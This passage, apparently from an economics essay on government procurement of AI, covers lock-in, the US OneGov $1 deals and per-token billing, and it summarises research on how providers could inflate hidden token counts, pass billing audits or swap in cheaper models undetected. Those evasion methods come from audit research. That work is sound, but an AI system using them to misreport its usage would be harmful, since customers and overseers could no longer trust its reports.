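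Retailers responded by making comparison harder. It was fairly common for a shop to list a module at $1 and charge $40 for shipping. When Pricewatch capped the fee for ordinary shipping at $11, one company warned that orders sent that way might take two weeks to arrive. Others sold the cheapest version with no warranty and a 20% charge on returns. The retailer in the study earned an average markup of about 12%, compared with the 3% to 6% that would be expected from the price sensitivity of its cheapest products.

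Ellison and Ellison found support for two explanations. The first is that obfuscation makes searching harder, so customers stop before they find the best offer. The second applies even if customers correctly guess every price. A shop attracts them with a poor version of a product and earns its profit on upgrades. Cutting the advertised price then mostly brings in bargain hunters who never upgrade, so rivals have little reason to undercut one another.

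The upgrade explanation is more about how vendors charge than about how their software works. The search explanation applies when products are hard to compare, as AI bids are when they quote different accuracy measures on different data. But a public buyer writes the form on which every vendor replies, which gives it control over how bids are presented that Pricewatch's customers did not have. A city loses that control when its staff buy subscriptions by payment card.

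Memory shoppers could have found out what they were getting by reading the small print. Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, assume that even a careful, rational buyer can't be certain of a product's quality. In their model, the seller chooses whether to make a good product or a bad one, and earns more on each bad one it sells, for example because bad ones cost less to make. The seller can also make the product more complex, which makes the buyer's evaluation more likely to be wrong.

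Suppose an agency thinks that 80% of products of some type are good, and buys a product if it is at least 50% sure that the product is good. If its evaluation of a simple product is wrong 10% of the time, an unfavourable result cuts its confidence to 31%, and it doesn't buy. If its evaluation of a more complex product is wrong 30% of the time, the same result cuts its confidence only to 63%, and it buys anyway. The complexity helps the seller of a bad product. It can also help the seller of a good one, who would otherwise lose one sale in ten to a false alarm.

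The incentive reverses when the agency is sceptical and won't buy without a favourable evaluation. Sellers then want a product that is simple enough to evaluate. Even the seller of a bad product may simplify it and hope that the evaluation mistakenly favours it.

In this model, products become more complex and worse when demand is strong or competition is weak. They also become more complex, but better, when the seller's interests move closer to the buyer's, because buyers then have good reason to be trusting. Complexity is therefore not proof of poor quality, which fits the results for the hospital scores.

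The central assumption, that no buyer can evaluate perfectly, holds for AI. The conditions for bad complexity are also present, since agencies are keen to buy and often do so without competition. The assumption that the agency's 80% estimate is correct is less safe. Asriyan and colleagues assume the buyer has an accurate idea of what share of products are good, but few public bodies have the records to estimate that.

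They also consider a case in which a simple design lets the buyer learn the quality for certain. Sellers then make only good products and keep them simple, because buyers would infer that a complex product was bad. No real test is perfect, but the result is a good theoretical reason to make systems easy to test.

Sometimes complexity is what the buyer wants. A score with more inputs may catch more errors, and a chatbot that handles more languages serves more residents. Oehmke and Zawadowski (2025), in *The Tragedy of Complexity*, start from products like these. In their model a product's value depends on its complexity and on how well the buyer understands it:

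understanding = time spent on the product ÷ complexity

A contract twice as long takes twice as much time to understand equally well. The buyer has a fixed amount of time to divide among its suppliers. Each supplier receives a share of the value of its own product, so it wants more of the buyer's time and ignores what this takes from the others.

Buyers spend little time examining a very simple product because it needs little, and little on an extremely complex one because they would never understand it anyway. Products of moderate complexity get the most attention, so suppliers make simple products too complicated and complex ones too simple. A vendor of a points table might add inputs and dashboards that nobody needs, while a vendor of a language model might reduce it to a polished demonstration.

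Procurement staff have limited time, and hours spent on one bidder's technical annex are hours they can't spend on another's test results. The supplier's share fits less well, because a vendor on a fixed-price contract earns the same whether or not staff understand the product, so after signing it has less reason to compete for their time. Oehmke and Zawadowski suggest that a buyer could commit in advance to a set amount of time for each supplier, so that added complexity would win no extra attention. An agency could easily try this when it scores bids, though it would have to guess how much time to set.

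*Markets for Models* (Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu, 2025) studies firms that sell predictions, which makes them the closest to AI vendors, though its main result isn't about complexity. The paper divides a model's error into systematic bias, variance caused by chance variation in its training data, and noise that no model can remove. A buyer can purchase several models and average their predictions, which cancels some of the variance but not the bias that the models share. When two or more firms compete, each can charge only for the improvement that its model adds.

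An established vendor can keep a rival out by choosing a worse model whose mistakes resemble the rival's. Suppose the vendor's best model has an error of 10, averaging it with the rival's model would cut the error to 6, and each point of reduction is worth $1m to the buyer. The rival could charge up to $4m, so it would enter the market if entry cost $3m. If the established vendor instead chooses a more biased model, with an error of 11 and mistakes more like the rival's, averaging cuts the error only to 8.2. The rival could then charge at most $2.8m, so it stays out. The buyer is left with a worse model and no competing offer, and the established vendor can charge for the model's whole benefit.

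In this model, buyers can see each vendor's technique but not its data, which is realistic for companies that describe their methods and guard their datasets. But the result also depends on buyers combining rival products, and a benefits office normally buys only one. The result does not support the idea that vendors overcomplicate their products, since a more biased model is often simpler. For procurement, it shows only that a buyer who knows which technique a vendor used may still get a deliberately inferior product.

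### What an overestimate is worth

These theories assume that buyers are right, on average, about what they are getting. A vendor can profit more easily if buyers consistently overrate its product.

Suppose a transparent tool is worth 100 to an agency and costs 40 to supply. Anyone who can read the tool can copy it, so competition pushes the price down to 40 and leaves the agency 60 better off. A second vendor offers an opaque tool that also costs 40 to supply. It is worth 90, but the agency thinks it is worth 110. The agency will choose the opaque tool if it expects to be at least 60 better off, so the vendor can charge up to 50. The last column of the table shows a different opaque tool that is better than the transparent one and that the agency values correctly.

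| | Transparent tool | Overrated opaque tool | Better opaque tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| Value the agency expects | 100 | 110 | 105 |
| Highest price | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Vendor's gain | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Agency's gain | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Total gain | 60 | 50 | 65 |

The agency overrates the tool by 20 and loses the same amount by choosing it. Half of that loss goes to the vendor as profit, and the other half benefits nobody because the tool is worse than the one it replaced.

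If the agency knew that the opaque tool was worth 90, it would pay at most 30 for it. The vendor can't supply it for less than 40, so there would be no sale. The vendor profits from opacity here only because the agency overestimates the tool's value, and a small overestimate wouldn't be enough. An agency that valued the tool at 99 would offer 39, and the vendor would still refuse.

No vendor in the example has much reason to correct the agency. The opaque tool's vendor would lose the sale. The transparent tool's vendors sell at cost, so they have no profit to spend on a public trial, and any vendor that did pay for one would share the benefit with everyone else selling the same tool. Akerlof similarly argued that the rewards for good quality in used cars go mostly to sellers as a group. The agency has the best reason to find out, because a test that revealed the true value would save it 20.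 It should therefore be willing to pay up to 20 for such a test.

Buyers may have several reasons for overrating a product, including a taste for whatever looks sophisticated. The arithmetic is the same whatever the reason.

### Secrecy and the cost of development

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* that companies can profit from the intellectual property in a black box. A company would struggle to charge much for a rule that fits on an index card. Any court could apply the four-line CORELS list for free, whereas COMPAS brings in fees. Rudin adds that a company selling scores isn't necessarily responsible when one is wrong and, for example, a prisoner is held too long.

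The reply is that somebody has to pay for finding the four lines. Gathering records, running the search and testing the result all cost money, which a firm that sells at the cost of supply can't recover. Suppose developing the better opaque tool costs 3 per sale. If the vendor keeps the tool secret, it charges 45 and still makes 2. If it has to publish the tool, rivals copy it, the price falls to 40, and the vendor loses 3 on every sale. A vendor that expects this won't build the tool, and the improvement from 100 to 105 never happens.

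This is a serious objection to a rule that every vendor must publish its model, but it doesn't apply to every useful model. Hospitals have NEWS, and Wisconsin built its dropout system itself. A public body can also pay a developer to build a model and then publish it, so the developer doesn't depend on sales.

The objection also justifies less secrecy than some vendors claim. A firm needs to stop rivals from copying its product, but a rival can't rebuild a model from its error rate. The eCART team published a validation study while the product remained proprietary. Vendors can't justify withholding accuracy figures from cities by citing development costs, whatever the law allows.

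## How does lock-in begin, and how does opacity deepen it?

A public body often keeps a poor system when the contract ends because leaving would cost too much. Economists call this lock-in. The switching cost is everything the buyer would have to spend or lose to change supplier, including the cost of moving its data, retraining staff and testing the replacement. Vendors know about these costs when they make their first offer, so a low initial price may be a poor guide to what the system will eventually cost.

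### A low price first, a high price later

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) sets out the standard model. Two identical vendors compete for one buyer over two years, and neither can commit to a second-year price. Suppose a year of service costs a vendor 100, and switching vendors costs the buyer 60. In the second year, the vendor that lost the first contract will offer to take over for 100. Accepting would cost the buyer 160, so the current vendor can charge just under 160 and keep the customer.

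Both vendors can see in the first year that the winner will make a profit of 60 in the second. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, that profit is worth 54 today. Each vendor is therefore willing to lose up to 54 to win the customer, and competition pushes the first price down to 46. With a yearly cost *c*, a switching cost *s* and a discount factor *d* (here 0.9):

first price = *c* − *ds*

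later price = *c* + *s*

Farrell and Klemperer's own version leaves out discounting, so their first price is simply *c* − *s*.

The buyer pays 46 in the first year and 160 in the second, which is worth 190 today. If switching were free, it would pay 100 each year, which is also worth 190. So in this version lock-in neither hurts the buyer nor benefits the vendor. This holds even if the buyer never thinks beyond the first year, because the vendors still compete away the later profit.

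Foresight starts to matter when the vendors differ. Suppose several vendors sell an open product that costs them 95 a year to supply and costs the buyer nothing to leave, so competition keeps its price at 95. Another vendor sells a closed product that costs 100 a year to supply and costs the buyer 60 to leave. Once the buyer has adopted the closed product, switching to an open one would mean paying 60 to leave and 95 for the new product, so the closed vendor can charge up to 155 in the second year.

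| Offer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open product | 95 | 95 | 180.5 |
| Closed product, at the lowest price its vendor can afford | 50.5 | 155 | 190 |
| Closed product, priced just to win on year 1 | 94 | 155 | 233.5 |

A buyer that adds up both years chooses the open product, because the closed vendor can't match it without losing money. But if the buyer scores bids on the first year alone, the closed vendor can win by undercutting the open product's price of 95 by just 1, and the buyer then pays 60 more in the second year. Scoring bids on whole-life cost would prevent this, provided the buyer can estimate the later price.

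The first-year bargain also disappears if nobody competes for the first contract. A vendor that receives a direct award can charge 100 or more in the first year, instead of 46, and still charge 160 in the second. Governments acquire much of their AI without a competition, so many may be paying the high later price without getting the low first one.

Even where vendors compete, the simple model probably understates how much switching costs hurt customers. Klemperer (2005) reports in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that switching costs raise profits in most theoretical models, because each firm concentrates on its existing customers and competes less for its rivals'. The pricing pattern also distorts what people buy. If a printer is cheap and its ink is expensive, customers may buy a bigger printer than they need and then print too little. Klemperer says there is little convincing evidence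 from real markets on whether switching costs raise profits, although limited laboratory evidence suggests they do.

US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to choose a vendor they already used, according to a 1993 study by Greenstein that Farrell and Klemperer cite. This held even after Greenstein controlled for other reasons why an agency and a vendor might suit each other.

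### What an agency would have to redo

Klemperer defines a switching cost as one that arises whenever a customer makes an investment specific to one seller that they would have to repeat for another. With AI, much of that investment is the buyer's own work. The figures below, in thousands of dollars, are invented for a benefits office that wants to replace the software it uses to score claims and summarise letters.

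| What the office has built up | What it would have to redo | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data formats | Export old scores and case notes, and convert them | 8 |
| Integrations | Connect the new system to case files and staff log-ins | 15 |
| Prompts and fine-tuning | Rewrite instructions and train the new model on local examples | 10 |
| Staff habits | Retrain caseworkers and accept slower work for a while | 12 |
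| Past validation | Repeat the tests for accuracy, bias and security | 15 |
| Total | | 60 |

Some of these investments are easier to move than others. Prompts, the written instructions that staff give a language model, are easy to copy, but wording refined on one model may work less well on another. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on the buyer's own examples. The resulting adjustments work only in that model, but the buyer can reuse the examples if it kept them.

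Staff habits can lock in a customer even when switching takes little technical work. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, who thinks cheap AI deals for US agencies have created "behavioral" lock-in rather than the traditional technical kind. Tillipman said that most people stay with whatever they have because moving is a pain, and that having to destroy a Claude account full of projects would make her weep.

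### Replacing something nobody can describe

If the office uses the four-line points table from the earlier example, replacing its supplier is simple. It can give the table to any programmer, ask for software that adds up the points, and check that old claims get the same totals as before.

With the 200-field score, the office can't write down what it wants the new software to do. It knows that caseworkers treat a score above 80 as urgent, but an 80 from a rival's software could mean something different. It doesn't know which of the 200 fields affect the result, so it can't tell which data the next vendor will need. When the new software ranks claims in a different order, the office can't tell whether it is catching more errors or fewer.

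To deal with this, the office might run both systems side by side for six months and recheck the claims on which they disagree. If that raises the switching cost from 60 to 110, the later price in the two-year model rises to 210 and the first price falls to 1. Opacity can therefore make the first offer look more generous, because the vendor expects to recover more later.

Farrell and Klemperer point out that firms can also exploit locked-in customers through low quality, just as well as through high prices, and that agreeing the price in advance doesn't easily solve this when quality is hard to put in a contract. For example, a vendor could hold its price steady and switch to a worse AI model that costs less to run. In the standard economic model, buyers know the quality of every product and would notice the change, but a benefits office that checks only the claims its software ranks highest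 might miss it.

The office can remove a large part of the extra switching cost without an interpretable model. If it has kept the rechecked claims and marked letters from its earlier tests, it can require any replacement to do at least as well on them. It can also test its current system on new cases every few months to see whether quality has fallen. Even a readable system can have high switching costs, for instance if a vendor publishes its points table but keeps ten years of case notes in a format that only its own software can open.

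### The $1 deals

The US government has recently bought AI at prices close to the 1 in that example. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, negotiates directly with software companies on behalf of the whole government through its OneGov programme. In 2025 it agreed one-year offers with three AI companies. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for ChatGPT, and Google charged each $0.47 for Gemini. Anthropic charged $1 for Claude, though reports differ on whether that was per agency or per user.

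According to a GSA official quoted by FedScoop, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers by May 2026, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. The three deals were due to end on 30 September, and in August GSA still had no public plan for what would follow. A distributor's page for Gemini said that customers "must renew at a per user price" after the promotion.

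OpenAI was the first to settle new terms. GSA (2026) announced a 27-month agreement, starting on 1 October, that gives agencies 50% off the price of tokens, the small units of text by which vendors measure use. The agreement has no access fee, minimum order or spending commitment. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month. For an agency with 10,000 users, that fee would have been $1.8m a year.

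Anthropic extended its $1 offer to 31 October. On 27 October, GSA announced a new agreement with the company that offered 40% off tokens and required no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Google extended its offer to 15 November and let it expire. Two days later, GSA's website showed a second extension, to 28 February 2027, Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

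| Product | First offer | Extended to | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Not extended | 50% off tokens until 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 31 October 2026 | 40% off tokens |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | 15 November 2026, then 28 February 2027 | None announced by 18 November |

Agencies therefore had little time to plan. Even the Center for Procurement Advocacy, whose members include vendors such as Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, asked the government to publish a list of discounted offers with their end dates and expected price rises, according to Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026). It also said that contractors should give agencies timely estimates of renewal costs.

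These deals clearly fit the first half of the model, the low introductory price. Tillipman wrote in March 2026 that the true costs of such deals come later, and that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." The second half, a high price for customers who can't easily leave, is harder to establish. Agencies now pay for what they use, but at a discount, and outsiders don't know what the service costs the vendors to run, so they can't tell whether half the usual rate is above or below that cost.

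The clearest sign of dependence came from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which gave Claude to its staff in December 2025. On 19 October 2026, with the $1 offer about to end, HHS gave notice that it would make an award to Anthropic without open competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that the department wanted chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis and administrative controls. HHS argued that only Claude could provide them because the requirement was "continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

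That reasoning is circular, since no rival can continue a Claude deployment. Tillipman called the notice an apparent admission of dependence and noted that HHS had listed fairly general chatbot functions. If HHS had instead stated how accurate the summaries must be, Google and OpenAI could have tried to meet that standard. HHS did describe the award as limited and interim, and said it would later hold a competition and make awards to several vendors. An agency with thousands of staff using a tool every day has a good reason to keep it running during that competition, but HHS had known from the start that the offer was temporary.

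In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026), a reporter for the news organisation ProPublica, compares the AI deals with Microsoft's response to a series of cyberattacks on the US government in the early 2020s, and draws the lesson that there is "no such thing as a free lunch". The Biden administration had asked technology companies for help. Microsoft pledged $150m in technical services to improve the government's digital security and offered government customers a "free" security upgrade.

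Security software is well suited to this kind of offer. An agency has to connect it to every account and device, train staff to read its alerts, and test it before relying on it. Replacing it means doing all that again and risking a gap in the agency's defences during the change. An agency can avoid this lock-in by agreeing the later price and the terms for leaving before it installs the free version. It also needs to count installation work as part of the price, even when the vendor supplies the labour.

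### When the buyer has to leave

In the two-year model, no buyer switches, because the current vendor always sets its price just low enough to keep them. Real buyers sometimes have to leave for reasons unrelated to price, and then they bear the full switching cost.

The US Department of Defense signed a $200m contract with Anthropic in July 2025, but the two later disagreed over how the department could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts its own use of Claude and its contractors' use on Pentagon work. The Trump administration also announced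 a government-wide ban.

The Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and the legal fight was still unresolved in late October.

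The dispute shows that an agency may need a replacement at short notice, even when it is happy with the product and the price. It doesn't show how long replacing Claude would take. Those rulings concern only the Pentagon's legal powers, and the length of the litigation doesn't measure replacement time, because a department can remove software while a case continues or keep using it for reasons unrelated to engineering.

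HHS offers a more direct comparison because two parts of the department responded to the ban differently. HHS's Food and Drug Administration had been running its Elsa chatbot on Claude, and FedScoop reports that the agency began moving it to Gemini earlier in 2026, after the ban. Yet in October HHS said that it needed to keep Claude for other work. The difference may be that Elsa is the agency's own chatbot, so engineers can change the underlying model without changing the interface staff use. Employees who use Claude directly have to move their projects and learn another product. FedScoop doesn't report how long the Elsa change took or whether its answers got worse, so the case shows only that an agency could start such a move.

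### What keeps switching costs down

General-purpose language models are in some ways easier to replace than older government software. Several vendors accept requests in the same or a very similar format, so an agency's programmers can often send requests to a different model by changing a few settings. An agency can also put its own software between staff and the models to store the prompts, documents and test cases. It still has to test a new model, because the answers may differ, but it doesn't have to rebuild the rest of the system.

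Vendors still compete after the first contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell to agencies through the same programme, and an agency can use more than one of them. Since the new OpenAI and Anthropic agreements have no minimum purchase, an agency can move a tenth of its work to a rival and compare the results without paying for capacity it no longer uses. A large fixed fee would make that comparison much more expensive.

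The new pricing also gives agencies some protection. Farrell and Klemperer explain that a firm can exploit its existing customers most easily when it can charge them more than new ones. If it has to charge everyone the same, a high price drives away new customers. OpenAI says that over a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT, and that the new deal extends access to about 23 million people, including state and local staff. So OpenAI has a strong reason to keep the common price attractive for now. That reason will weaken as the number of new customers falls, and the agreement guarantees the discount only until the end of 2028.

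Agencies have also saved money. GSA puts the savings from its OneGov AI deals at about $1.4bn, or about $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million employees with access. This probably overstates the benefit if GSA measured it against normal prices, because few agencies would have paid those prices for every employee. Still, agencies got a year of use for almost nothing, and Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing service, said they had wanted to try the tools before committing to a long procurement. Such a trial is valuable to an agency that records how well each tool performs and is prepared to leave, but an agency that does neither mainly becomes dependent on the tools.

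The winter of 2026–27 will be a rough test of how strong that dependence is. Until the end of February, agencies can get Gemini for $0.47 while OpenAI and Anthropic charge for each token. If switching were easy and the products were equally good, agencies would move much of their routine work to Gemini. Some may stay with ChatGPT or Claude because they think it is better, and only agencies that have tested the alternatives on their own work will be able to distinguish that preference from lock-in.

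## How do prices and billing units reward complexity?

OpenAI's incentives changed when US agencies moved from the $1 ChatGPT offer to paying by the token. Each extra question from staff used to cost the company money and bring in nothing, but now it brings in revenue. Some other pricing methods make it profitable to sell a system that is bigger or harder to run than the job requires.

### What each charge rewards

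The table shows who pays, or profits, when a system does more computing for each task or needs more work from the vendor. It assumes that the price covers the vendor's costs and includes support, unless the vendor sells support separately.

| Charge | More computing per task | More support and changes | What the buyer can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per user | Vendor pays | Vendor pays | Accounts |
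| Per case | Vendor pays | Vendor pays | Cases, from its own files |
| Per token | Vendor profits | Vendor pays | Only the visible text |
| Licence plus consulting | Whoever runs the servers pays | Vendor profits | Hours on a timesheet |
| Bundle with other software | Vendor pays | Vendor pays | The total price, but not the AI's share |
| By result | Vendor pays | Vendor pays | Results, if it verifies them |

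A vendor that charges per user profits most from account holders who rarely log in. It has no reason to use more computation on each question, and some reason to answer with a cheaper model. Complexity can still increase its revenue if a long list of features persuades the buyer to open more accounts.

A fee per case encourages the vendor to keep the model cheap to run, but also to seek more cases. The vendor may suggest scoring every claim every month, including claims that no caseworker would ever recheck. The office can easily check the bill because it knows how many claims it sent, provided the contract says whether a reopened claim counts twice.

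A licence with paid consulting rewards complexity most directly. Suppose a new law requires the benefits office to check for income changes over the past six months instead of three. Staff can make this change to the points table by editing one line, but for the 200-field score they have to ask the vendor to rebuild the data, retrain the model and repeat the tests. At 80 hours and $200 an hour, that costs $16,000. Even if the vendor didn't make the system hard to change on purpose, it has little reason to make changes easier, because that would reduce its future fees. A fixed annual fee that covers such changes would reverse the incentive, though the vendor might then ration its help.

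Bundling AI with other software hides the price of the AI. A rival that sells a summarising tool for $5 per user has to compete with a feature that looks free, even if the office software vendor raised its price by $8 to cover the feature. The vendor gains from offering many features but loses money when the buyer's staff use them heavily.

When a buyer pays by result, the vendor bears the cost of needless complexity, because it earns the same for each error whether a points table or a neural network found it. But the vendor then has a reason to seek more results even if they create too much work for the buyer. Suppose it earns $50 for each error that caseworkers confirm. If it flags 500 claims and they confirm 150 errors, it earns $7,500. If it flags 2,000 claims and they confirm 250 errors, it earns $12,500, but the office has to recheck 1,500 more claims to find 100 more errors.

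### One letter, three prices

When a vendor charges by the token, the choice of technique greatly affects its revenue. Suppose the benefits office receives 100,000 letters a year and wants software to sort them into eight categories, such as appeals and changes of address. Each letter, together with the instructions, comes to 1,000 tokens. The office could use a small model that returns only the category, a large model that reasons before it answers, or an agent, which is software that lets a model take several steps and consult other systems, in this case the claimant's file.

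The prices here are round figures for illustration, not any vendor's list prices. The small model costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1 per million output tokens, and the large one costs $4 and $20. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of leading reasoning models at tens of dollars per million tokens, which is in line with the $20 figure.

| Option | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per letter | Cost per year |
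|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1,000 | 10 | $0.00021 | $21 |
| Large model | 1,000 | 1,000 | $0.024 | $2,400 |
| Agent, ten steps with the large model | 55,000 | 5,000 | $0.32 | $32,000 |

Most of the agent's bill is for processing the same text again. A language model retains nothing from its earlier steps, so the software resends the whole record each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the software sends 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens over ten steps. Over twenty steps it would send 210,000, raising the cost per letter to $1.04. Discounts for repeated text would lower these figures, but the agent would still be by far the most expensive option.

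The extra cost may be worth paying. Suppose each misfiled letter wastes $5 of staff time, and the small model misfiles 4% of letters, the large model 2% and the agent 1.5%. Moving from the small model to the large one then saves $10,000 of staff time for an extra $2,379. Moving from the large model to the agent saves only another $2,500 for an extra $29,600, so the large model is the best choice for the office. But a reseller that adds 20% to the token bill would earn about $4 a year from the small model, $480 from the large one and $6,400 from the agent, so it would earn less by recommending the large model than by recommending the agent.

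Falling prices weaken this incentive. If every token price dropped by 90%, the agent would cost $2,960 a year more than the large model, which is close to the $2,500 it saves. Vendors also sell cheap small models, and an office that pays by the token can send its easy letters to one and keep the savings. But a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per letter. After the 90% cut, the agent would still cost $3,200 a year, more than the large model cost before the cut.

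### Can the buyer check a token bill?

The office can count its letters more easily than its tokens, because the same text can be divided into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and double the charge for the same word. The customer sees only the text, and pays the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the provider reports.

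Requiring providers to publish the probability the model gave to each token would let customers challenge an unlikely division of the text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is NP-hard, meaning no fast method is known for every case. But a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. Their algorithm splits a few tokens, checks whether the model could plausibly have produced the result, and reports the true count if not. On 600 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, it overcharged users of a small Llama model by up to 11.2%.

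That figure depends on generous settings. When the researchers restricted the model to likelier tokens, the maximum fell to 1.8% and then to 0.28%. They also ran the model with the high randomness people use for creative writing, while an office that summarises letters would normally choose a lower setting. However, a provider that doesn't publish probabilities doesn't have to pass a plausibility check.

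Reasoning models make checking harder because they write long workings before they answer, and vendors typically hide these workings but charge for them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement in its documentation that reasoning tokens are "billed as output tokens", and shows one request that used 2,624 of them. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that hidden tokens often outnumber visible ones by more than ten to one. A customer may therefore be unable to see most of the tokens it pays for.

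CoIn is an auditing method that would let an outsider check the count without reading the workings. It has three steps:

- The provider turns each hidden token, and each block of tokens, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It combines these into a single code that commits it to a particular set of tokens.
- The auditor picks some tokens at random and checks that they match the code, so the provider can't simply invent a total.
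- Small neural networks judge whether the sampled tokens belong in their block and whether the block has anything to do with the answer. This is meant to catch padding.

CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated bills when the provider had added three false tokens for every real one, but only 40.1% when the provider had added one false token for every ten real ones. A single audit would therefore usually miss a modest overcharge, which is what a careful cheat would choose. The method also needs the provider's cooperation. Hoque and colleagues later showed that providers could pass CoIn and two other audits with inflated token counts, because all three rely on evidence that the provider supplies or influences.

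A provider can also earn more by making answers longer, even if it counts honestly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*. The auditor sends each question twice, once with an added request for a longer answer. If a hidden instruction is already stretching the answers, the request lengthens them less than it normally would. The test flagged seven of 15 real services. The seven weren't necessarily cheating, because Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed step that lengthens answers, even one the provider says is meant to improve them.

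### Paying for one model and getting another

A provider may count tokens correctly but run a different model from the one the customer is paying for. A smaller model costs less to run, and a provider can also cut costs by quantising a model, which means storing its parameters with less precision. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether customers can detect such substitutions.

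Classifiers trained to tell the writing of four models from that of their quantised versions were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Benchmarks were little help either. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its quantised version scored 77.8%. A statistical comparison of outputs could detect substitution in some larger models, but not when the provider substituted the model for only a fifth of requests. Token probabilities were the most informative evidence, but the auditor needs its own copy of the genuine model to compare them with, which rules out proprietary models. Several providers also didn't release the probabilities at all.

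If nobody can tell a substitute model's answers from the original's, the customer may have lost very little. The provider does keep a saving that the customer might have shared, and the substitute may make rare mistakes that the tests missed. A much weaker model is a greater risk to a benefits office, but the office can detect one by rerunning its 300 marked letters from time to time.

### Tests of real services

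The evidence of wrong bills and substituted models mostly concerns resellers, which pass a customer's requests on to a model's developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer access in countries where the developers don't sell. The researchers tested 24 model connections at three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% when the researchers bought access from Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues say that a failed check is reason to suspect substitution but doesn't prove it.

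Billing problems were less common among the ten commercial resellers tested in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026). For GPT-4o, OpenAI's own bill was correct, and eight resellers charged exactly what their published prices implied. The other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%.

A bill can match the published prices and still be hard to explain. For *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to the official services and to 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra input tokens. A question counted as 36 tokens at OpenAI was counted as 4,416 at two of them. The researchers could check the charges at six resellers, and all six charged the listed price for the tokens they reported. One of the six was among the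 five that reported extra tokens, so its customers paid for those tokens.

Wu and colleagues don't allege misconduct. A reseller may add long instructions to every request, which would use real tokens, or it may have changed how it counts tokens, and the customer can't tell which. Paying more didn't guarantee quality. In the first round, answers differed suspiciously from the official model's at seven of the ten cheap resellers and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more.

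None of this shows that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has overcharged anyone. The 2025 papers show only that a provider could misreport tokens. The large vendors also have more to lose than an anonymous reseller if a customer catches them misreporting, so a public body that buys direct runs less risk than these tests might suggest, though it still has to trust the vendor's count of hidden tokens. A body that buys through an intermediary can repeat Wu and colleagues' comparison with a few dozen requests.

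### Bills that customers could verify

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider divides it into tokens, so the provider gains nothing by reporting extra tokens. They prove that any price that adds up token by token must depend on characters to remove that incentive. A provider could convert its prices by multiplying the price per token by the average number of tokens per character. At four characters per token, $20 per million tokens becomes $5 per million characters.

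If the provider charged by the character, its average profit would stay the same, but its profit on each answer would vary. In the tests with the small Llama model, between 92% and 94% of answers remained profitable. The unprofitable answers tended to be in languages other than English, where each token covers fewer characters. Charging by the character would still reward long answers, and it wouldn't help with hidden workings, because the customer can't count their characters.

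Customers who keep paying by the token could collect evidence over time. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a running score that starts at 1. After each query, the auditor updates it:

new score = old score × (1 + *λE*)

*E* is the gap between the number of tokens the provider reported and the average number the model would use for the same text, and *λ* is the weight given to that gap. An honest provider's gaps average out to zero, so its score does not tend to rise. If *λE* is 0.05 on every query for a dishonest provider, its score passes 20 after 62 queries. An honest provider has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

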